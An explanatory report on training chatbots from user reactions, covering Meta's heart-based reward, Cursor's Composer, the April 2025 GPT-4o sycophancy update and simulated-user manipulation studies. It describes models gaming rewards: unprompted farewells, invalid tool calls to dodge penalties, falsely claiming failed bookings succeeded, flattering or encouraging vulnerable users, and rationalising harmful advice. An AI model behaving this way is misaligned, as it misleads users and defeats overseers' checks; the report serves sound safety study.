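The heart classifier was one of three reward models. The other two, for helpfulness and safety, were trained on annotators' comparisons. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. All three versions used a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and differed only in the weight on hearts. Meta then randomly assigned each user to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

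| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average score from the heart classifier | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live heart rate | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

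Hearts per million prompts were about 1,000 for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The 95% intervals for the gains are wide, at roughly 1% to 19% for the moderate version and 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. They are probably still too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. The aggressive version's gain is well established, but the moderate version's could be close to zero.

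The classifier's average scores rose by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the actual heart rates but within the margins of error. So the classifier still predicted hearts fairly well after the model had trained on its scores. The bigger problem was that a response could earn more hearts without being better.

The paper's abstract and introduction give the impression that the model gained hearts without losing helpfulness or safety, but the table shows that both got worse. Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because the zero point of a reward trained on comparisons is arbitrary, but the gaps between scores are more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that scores 0.07 lower than another (the moderate version's loss) wins about 48% of comparisons with it, and one that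 scores 0.25 lower (the aggressive version's loss) wins about 44%. The aggressive version's loss is noticeable but not dramatic. The scores came from the helpfulness reward model, which was also a target in training, rather than from people.

Responses changed mostly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Their average length changed by no more than 2%. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

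Meta chose hearts partly for their link with retention, but the researchers give no retention figures for the live test. The aggressive version raised the share of messages that got a heart from 0.1% to 0.128%. In the researchers' earlier analysis, each 10-percentage-point increase in the feedback ratio was associated with an odds ratio of 1.08 for retention. If that ratio is the share of messages that got a heart, and if hearts cause people to stay, the aggressive version would be expected to raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

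### Learning to say goodbye

Users often give hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Training on hearts made the model say goodbye more often, even when the user wasn't ending the conversation. In one example, a user greets the chatbot, which replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, a user types gibberish several times, and the chatbot says goodbye each time.

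These extra goodbyes probably produced few of the extra hearts. If "bye" messages remained twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the overall heart rate by only about 2%. Most of the 28% gain must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone. The goodbyes are easier to recognize as reward hacking than the warmer tone is, since it is hard to say whether a warmer answer is better.

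Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but most of the increase in "bye" was already present in the moderate one. The greeting example also compares the moderate version with the baseline. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A lower weight on hearts prevented the repeated farewells, but the model still tended to close conversations early.

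The researchers suggest, but did not test, rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. A farewell would then earn a reward when the user was leaving, but not in reply to a greeting.

### What a classifier adds

Han and colleagues didn't compare their method with KTO, so their results don't show which method would have led to more hearts. But a classifier suited their data, partly because hearts supply only positive labels. Training on both labels with KTO would have meant marking 999 out of 1,000 responses as undesirable, including many good ones.

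A classifier trained on the same labels has a similar bias, but it can score responses that no user has seen, which let Meta choose the best of four new answers. Developers can also balance its scores against scores for safety and helpfulness, which is harder when they train the policy directly on the heart labels.

A team can also use the classifier to check a new model before release, by running the model on a fixed set of prompts and holding it back if its average score is lower than the current model's. Han and colleagues recommend adding separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety, because the heart score mostly reflects positive tone. The check is also less independent if the new model was trained on the same classifier, since any flaw in the classifier that the model has learned to exploit will raise its score.

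### A second Meta team stops short of training on thumbs

Another team at Meta reached a more cautious conclusion. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained separate classifiers to predict thumbs-up, thumbs-down and heart reactions, written feedback, and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

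The thumbs-up and continuation classifiers largely agreed with the team's main reward model, which had learned from annotators' comparisons. But the team judged the feedback classifiers unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the classifier favors long answers over questions.
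- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues connect this with the flattery problem that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs widely between, for example, romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier can predict reactions by recognizing the type of conversation, without judging the response.
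- The classifier pays too much attention to how happy the user already seemed in earlier turns.

In theory, romantic role-play can get more thumbs-up than image generation without harming reinforcement learning. But if the classifier can predict most reactions from the type of conversation alone, it may learn less about what makes one answer better than another.

Nie and colleagues therefore used the thumbs-up and continuation classifiers only as extra scores for choosing training examples. Their system generates several responses to a real user's prompt, ranks them, and keeps the best one if its reward is high enough. The model is then fine-tuned on the kept responses. A flawed classifier can still pick the wrong response, but reinforcement learning would repeatedly push the model toward whatever the classifier scores too highly.

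Paid annotators' comparisons didn't prevent reward hacking either. Version 12's win rate over its predecessor was 70.7% when scored by a reward model trained on user conversations, but only 43.7% when scored by one trained on internal conversations. In the live test, the number of people using the characters hardly changed, and engagement among those who used them fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also jumped. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model may be exploiting the reward.

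In week-long live tests, seven of the eight versions released after launch did better than the model they were compared with. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users engaged with them. The tests can't show what the ratings contributed, because the team was also adding annotators' comparisons, changing its training algorithm and introducing image generation, which alone raised regular use by 1.7%. Engagement is also a different goal from accuracy, and people may spend longer with a character for reasons unrelated to the quality of its answers.

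Nie and colleagues found that a habit like saying "bye" can also spread when a model imitates earlier turns of the conversations it trains on. They removed all emojis from the text given to the reward model, so it could not reward them, but the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. Similar imitation may partly explain the repeated farewells in the other Meta study, since each goodbye becomes an example for the next response.

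### Questions, silence and missing penalties

Both Meta teams found that positive reactions discourage a model from asking questions. The coding company Cursor had the opposite problem. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on what users do after a response. Daily Dose of DS dates the account to March 2026 and gives two examples of these signals: whether the user keeps an edit and whether they send a dissatisfied follow-up. These signals are not ratings, but each one also applies to a single response.

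Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could bring a penalty, but a clarifying question could not. If, for example, a difficult edit has a 30% chance of earning +1 and a 70% chance of earning −1, its average reward is −0.4, so a question that earns 0 is the better choice. Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

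Meta labeled every response without a heart as 0, the lowest possible label. Users rarely give a heart to a clarifying question, so these questions looked worse than cheerful answers. The way developers score responses that get no reaction can therefore affect whether a model learns to ask too many questions or too few.

Discarding unclear cases can also go wrong. Cursor originally left out of training any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as negative examples. Leaving out unrated responses is safer when the model can't influence which ones are left out.

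Cursor can train and release a new version of Composer every five hours, using billions of tokens of user interactions each time. Jackson and colleagues report that in a live test of Composer 1.5, edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, but they don't give the number of users or a margin of error. These measures also closely match the training signals, so the test shows that users reacted better, but not that the code had fewer bugs.

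Cursor had earlier used live feedback for Tab, its code completion tool, where users accept or ignore each suggestion. According to a summary by ZenML, the trained model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main improvement was that the tool interrupted programmers with fewer unwanted suggestions.

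### Finding faults and choosing examples

A company with only a few hundred ratings can still use them to find out what is going wrong. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA did this with an internal chatbot available to more than 30,000 employees. The chatbot received 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down ratings. If all of them came from the three months the team studied, users rated roughly 5% of their queries.

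The chatbot first sends each question to one of seven specialized components, then rephrases it and searches company documents. A thumbs-down doesn't show which step failed, so the team had to trace the complaints to their causes. They found that 26 came from questions sent to the wrong component, such as a question about vacation allowances that went to the component for public holidays. They attributed about another 3.2% to bad rephrasing. More than 90% of the complaints had other causes.

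The team used a language model as a judge to find routing errors. It flagged 140 cases, but only 32 (23%) were real errors. The paper reports that the judge detected errors at a rate of 77%, which matches the share of flagged cases that were false alarms.

The team then combined 729 original examples with the 32 corrections and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on part of that set. The model chose the right component in 96% of the remaining examples, the same as the 70-billion-parameter model it was meant to replace. But the original examples may have used the larger model's choices as the correct answers. If so, the larger model's score would follow from how the team built the data, because 729 is 96% of the 761 total examples. The smaller model cut the time for this step from 0.26 to 0.08 seconds, a small reduction when a full answer takes about 12 seconds.

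For rephrasing, Shukla and colleagues chose four real mistakes and had a larger model write 5,000 synthetic examples based on them. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 73.8% to 77.5% on a held-out tenth of these examples. The team tested both changes offline and doesn't report whether employees gave fewer thumbs-down ratings afterwards.

Airbnb collected more detailed feedback from its customer-support staff. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 40 staff members judge suggested replies while working on more than 5,000 real cases. Staff saw two suggestions, chose the better one and recorded whether they would use it. They also marked which company documents were relevant. The researchers trained the model with ORPO, which, like DPO, requires pairs of responses.

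This is mainly evidence about comparisons, but the decision to use a reply is a verdict on that reply alone. The researchers tested whether it improved the training data:

| Training data | Helpfulness | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Replies that staff clearly preferred | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Replies that staff clearly preferred and also used | 0.718 | 0.137 |

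Training on the preferred replies made the model more helpful but worse at citing the right documents. Training only on the preferred replies that staff had also used corrected the citation problem but reduced the gain in helpfulness. So a rating can add useful information even when a team already has comparisons.

In a test of the full system, staff preferred the new model's replies in 60% of cases and the old model's in 33%. They also used the suggestions 4.5% more often. These results show that the system helped staff, but Zhao and colleagues report no ratings from customers.

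### KTO on live thumbs

No company appears to have published results from training a model with KTO or a similar loss on live thumbs ratings, though some may train this way privately. The published tests of KTO by Ethayarajh and colleagues used public research datasets. Contextual AI, which promotes KTO as a way around the shortage of comparisons, argues that every company has suitable data because it can mark a customer interaction as desirable if it led to a sale. But a customer may leave because of the price even if the answer was good.

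Other experiments are similar but lack either real users or real thumbs ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) repeatedly trains models with KTO on thumbs ratings, but the users are simulated. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) covers real coding sessions, but its labels, such as success, partial success or failure, are based on what users wrote rather than on ratings they clicked. For example, a session gets a "partial" label when the user asks why the assistant overwrote a file.

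The closest case with real people is *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), an academic study in which people told a model which items to select. A language model read their replies and labeled each of the model's actions as good or bad, or in another version as good, bad or neutral. The researchers retrained the model and repeated the process over several rounds. Fine-tuning only on the actions labeled good worked best. KTO did worse, and with two labels it broke down in the second and third rounds, when the model began producing invalid commands such as "Deselect select".

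The researchers suspect that KTO works poorly over several rounds of training, though they acknowledge that better settings might have helped. This matters for products because a company would want to keep training as new ratings arrive. Searching for better settings is also hard while people are using the system.

One public dataset could support a more direct test. In 2022, Meta let US adults chat with BlenderBot 3, an early chatbot, on a public website and rate its messages thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes the conversations, which Meta released for research and used to develop a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Users could also give a reason for a thumbs-down, so researchers could train one model with KTO on the thumbs alone and check whether the reasons add anything. Although BlenderBot 3 was much weaker than current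 chatbots, the ratings came from real users.

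## Flattery and manipulation learned from ratings

The extra goodbyes that Meta's chatbot learned from heart reactions were mostly a nuisance. Training on approval can also teach a model sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or the users' own interests. This can happen even when users rate responses carefully and honestly.

### How sincere clicks can teach agreement

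Suppose many people ask a chatbot how long to take antibiotics for a cold. Sometimes it recommends five days, which is wrong because antibiotics don't work on viruses. Other times it explains this and advises against taking them. Of the users who get the wrong answer, 80% give it a thumbs-up because it sounds helpful and they believe it. Only 60% of the users who get the right answer give it a thumbs-up, because the others had hoped for a treatment.

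A reward model trained on these clicks learns a reward of 0.8 for the wrong answer and 0.6 for the right one. If the language model gave the wrong answer 20% of the time before training, the best policy with β at 0.1 gives it 65% of the time. Lowering β to 0.05, which penalizes change less, raises this to 93%. KTO also makes the wrong answer more probable and the right one less probable if 70% of all ratings are thumbs-up and the class weights balance the two labels.

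More ratings of the same kind don't help when raters tend to prefer the wrong answer. With ten ratings on each answer, the right one would still get more thumbs-up about one time in ten, by luck, but with 10,000 this would practically never happen. The extra data only makes the reward model prefer the wrong answer more reliably.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze this mechanism for reward models trained on comparisons. They assume unlimited data, so the bias in their analysis can't come from having too few labels. When training changes the policy only slightly, their result amounts to

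```
change in share of agreeing answers  ≈  p · (1 − p) · gap / β
```

Here *p* is the share of answers that agreed with the user's false belief before training, and the gap is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting the user. In the antibiotics example, the gap is 0.2. With β at 1, the share of wrong answers rises by about 3 percentage points.

The formula also shows that ratings do the most damage on questions the starting model already answers inconsistently. If the model gave the wrong answer only 0.1% of the time, training with β at 0.1 would raise that to about 0.7%, instead of 65%.

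Reward models don't always score agreement with the user above correction. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many responses made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest.

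User ratings may be more biased than these reward models, because users rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward answers that match their own misconceptions, so having someone else label the responses should reduce sycophancy. The newsletter Interconnects makes a similar argument. Both arguments are plausible guesses rather than experimental results.

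### What users approve of in practice

There is better evidence that people like being agreed with. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found in experiments that people clearly preferred AI that validates users unconditionally, across different scenarios and kinds of participants.

Real thumbs ratings show the same pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't their own, or with actions they might regret. The paper calls this "disempowerment potential". Examples include confirming a user's belief that people are persecuting them, declaring a partner toxic, and writing a romantic message that the user sends unchanged. The most common severe kind, distortion of the user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in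 1,000 ordinary conversations.

The researchers had a model classify the potential for these three harms in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the harms had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern held in every subject area, so it doesn't arise just because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

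Ratings were different when the conversation contained signs that the harm had already happened:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| The user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user had adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own | Well below average |
| The user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

People in the last two kinds of conversation often expressed regret, for example after sending a message Claude had written and then feeling that it wasn't really from them. People who had come to believe something false mostly kept believing it, so they had no reason to complain.

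Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer, so the study doesn't show that they preferred the harmful part. But if they had noticed the risk and disliked it, their ratings should have been lower. The study didn't train a model on the ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times, 2025).

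OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. Among other changes, it also altered how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

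OpenAI calls this an early assessment and says only that each change may have contributed. The Times is more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. It interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some anonymously, but doesn't say who gave this explanation or what tests supported it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version that OpenAI brought back. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else must have made the March version sycophantic. But OpenAI may have used ratings before April. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how the company teaches its models. Willison, however,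 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, took the April update to be the first time that thumbs data had influenced the model in this way.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behavior, and none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a live test liked it, and OpenAI sided with the users and released it. These live tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. If training has taught a model to win approval by flattery, a test that counts approval will record the flattery as an improvement.

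On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in response to its behavior. It began restoring the earlier version the next day and finished about 24 hours later. It promised to treat behavior problems as reasons to block a release even when live tests look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, and let volunteers try some versions early. It also said it would change how it uses feedback so as to favor long-term satisfaction. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said since then how much weight it now gives to ratings.

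### Changing the mix of rewards

Giving ratings less weight can help, but a limit that works for most questions can fail on those where the primary reward is only slightly higher for the right answer. Suppose the primary reward is 0.1 higher for the right answer about antibiotics, while the thumbs reward is 0.2 higher for the wrong one. If the two weights add up to one, the wrong answer gets the higher combined reward once the weight on thumbs exceeds one third. If the primary reward is only 0.02 higher for the right answer and the thumbs reward is unchanged, a weight above about 9% is enough.

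In Meta's experiment with hearts, giving the hearts a lower weight reduced the loss of helpfulness but didn't prevent it, even though helpfulness and safety had their own rewards.

Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 responses to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, then used the reward model to select among them. Selecting from more responses did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers. Such a reward model may be safer than raw thumbs ratings, but on these prompts it would not have counteracted a thumbs reward that favored disempowering answers.

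A more direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from making agreement more common. In the antibiotics example, it is 0.2, the difference in approval, and the share of wrong answers stays at 20%. They didn't test this penalty, but they cite earlier experiments in which subtracting a score for agreement reduced sycophancy. To apply the penalty, developers need a program that recognizes both false beliefs and subtle agreement with them, and the model may learn to exploit the program's mistakes.

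### Asking users later

Another remedy, in line with OpenAI's promise to favor long-term satisfaction, is to ask users for ratings after they have seen the consequences of a response. A traveler may give a thumbs-up when a chatbot says it has made a booking, but would be unlikely to do so after learning at the airport that the booking doesn't exist.

Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that asking for ratings later should catch more cases where users regret sending a message, because users who felt that regret gave low ratings. But users who had adopted false beliefs were still satisfied, and a later survey might only record that satisfaction. OpenAI has published no test comparing immediate with delayed ratings.

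Return visits are a poor substitute for delayed ratings. Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the live test were more likely to come back daily to the sycophantic version. A company that used return visits instead of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could therefore have released the same model.

### Manipulation of simulated users

Six months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had shown how far training on approval could go. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, talk to simulated users. They used KTO to train it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the new model. They chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble:

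| Conversation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking | A booking without problems, although the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A pleasant experience after trying something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks |
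| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. Before training, the model almost always behaved well, apart from some of the advice conversations and a tendency to agree about politics. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. Preliminary experiments with a different training method gave similar results, so KTO itself is unlikely to be the cause.

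Most real people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share of users who rewarded this. Even when the share was 2%, the model learned to encourage drug use with those users and gave the others appropriate advice.

A model can get more approval by targeting than by treating all users alike. If 2% of users approve only of encouragement and 98% approve only of good advice, giving everyone good advice satisfies 98%, while a model that can tell the two groups apart can satisfy everyone. In the experiment, the model could tell them apart from the background information in each conversation, which described the vulnerable users as gullible or overly dependent on the therapist. The researchers report that targeting also occurred when the background didn't mention gullibility. The model only needed some detail that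 correlated with users' ratings.

These experiments show what KTO can learn from bad ratings, but not how often real users give them. Other language models supplied all the feedback, and Williams and colleagues call the advice conversations unrealistic. Testing on real people would have been expensive and ethically difficult, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiments with thumbs ratings from real users.

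### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing publicly available safety data into the training. Harmful behavior in the therapy conversations barely fell, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But the models scored better on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

They also used GPT-4o-mini as a second judge to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a simple question about harm, a longer set of principles, and a five-point scale, removing anything rated above 2. In a fourth version, they used the judge's rejections as undesirable examples for KTO. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

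In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to discourage the user from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The judge detected lies more easily than suspicious changes of subject.

In the therapy and politics conversations, the judge caught most of the openly harmful answers, but the model still learned harmful behavior from borderline answers that the judge let through and users liked. Filtering with a second judge is therefore useful, but it doesn't make the remaining ratings safe to train on.

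Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers asked the trained model to think in a private scratchpad before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, which might have reassured someone who read only the justification.

### When the model can't tell users apart

A model can target users only if it has some clue about who will reward what. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when this clue is missing. They used reinforcement learning, rather than KTO, to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in conversations with simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The reward was the user's emotional reaction at the end, scored by the simulator.

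They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The forum's readers had found half of the posters at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of those found at fault that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seeking users left this figure almost unchanged. Each 10-point increase in the share of such users raised it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

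The model also cleared more of the people who were not at fault, and it distinguished them from the people who were at fault as well as it had before. It had become more willing to clear everyone, including people who explicitly asked for honesty. Across the runs in which a quarter or half of the users wanted validation, wrong endorsements rose by 11 points for posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who made no request.

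When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model learned to flatter selectively. It endorsed at least 96% of the people who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most others. This fits Williams and colleagues' finding. It also suggests that a chatbot's memory could change who gets flattered, since the model can use it to infer what a user wants to hear. OpenAI says that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

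Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the user's emotional reaction with a quality rating from a second model, which wasn't told the user's goal or instructed to reward agreement. When half of the users sought validation, wrong endorsements still rose by 13 points among users who asked for honesty, compared with 17 points under the original reward. The judge's input included the users' replies, so their pleasure at being validated probably influenced its ratings. Hiding those replies from the judge might reduce the effect, but the researchers didn't test this.

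### Sycophancy from earlier training

Ratings aren't the only source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families after each stage of training. These are the averages of their results for the three families, as percentages:

| Test | Pretrained model | After fine-tuning | After training on comparisons | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
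| Giving up a correct answer when challenged | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Flattering or sparing the user in personal advice | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

On the second and third tests, most of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning, before any training on comparisons. The comparison training raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points.

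This is good evidence that human feedback doesn't cause all sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about thumbs ratings, because the models learned from prepared pairs of responses rather than from users rating answers to their own questions. Ratings could also still make sycophancy worse. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, ratings can push a model that already agrees too often further than one that almost never does. Teams that want to limit the effect of ratings should therefore also check their fine-tuning examples for flattery.

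### Testing for sycophancy before release

A release test can keep a sycophantic model from reaching users, even if nobody knows which part of training caused the problem. OpenAI had no such test for the April update. Its *GPT-5 System Card* lists reduced sycophancy among the improvements in GPT-5, released in August 2025. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model on OpenAI's offline test, where lower is better. It also quotes results from early live tests, in which sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced further tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

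These are OpenAI's own measurements, and they don't show which change in training reduced sycophancy. They do suggest that a company can reduce it once it measures it. Some users disliked GPT-5 because they found it colder, so a team that judged the model by those users' ratings alone might have undone the improvement.

Standard tests can miss the flattery and manipulation that models learn from ratings. The manipulative models in Williams and colleagues' experiments often scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests than before training, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared. Zhang and colleagues' main model also stayed within about 4 points of its original score on a standard test, although the share of people at fault whom it wrongly endorsed rose by 6 to 25 points.

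Other tests may exaggerate the problem. Many count how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that this depends partly on how confident the model was in its original answer. A model that was unsure may change its answer easily without having become more sycophantic.

A team that trains on ratings needs tests that resemble its own product's conversations, including any background or memory the model can use to tell users apart. The tests should include people who are right as well as people who are wrong, as those of Zhang and colleagues did, because otherwise a model that criticizes everyone would get a perfect score.
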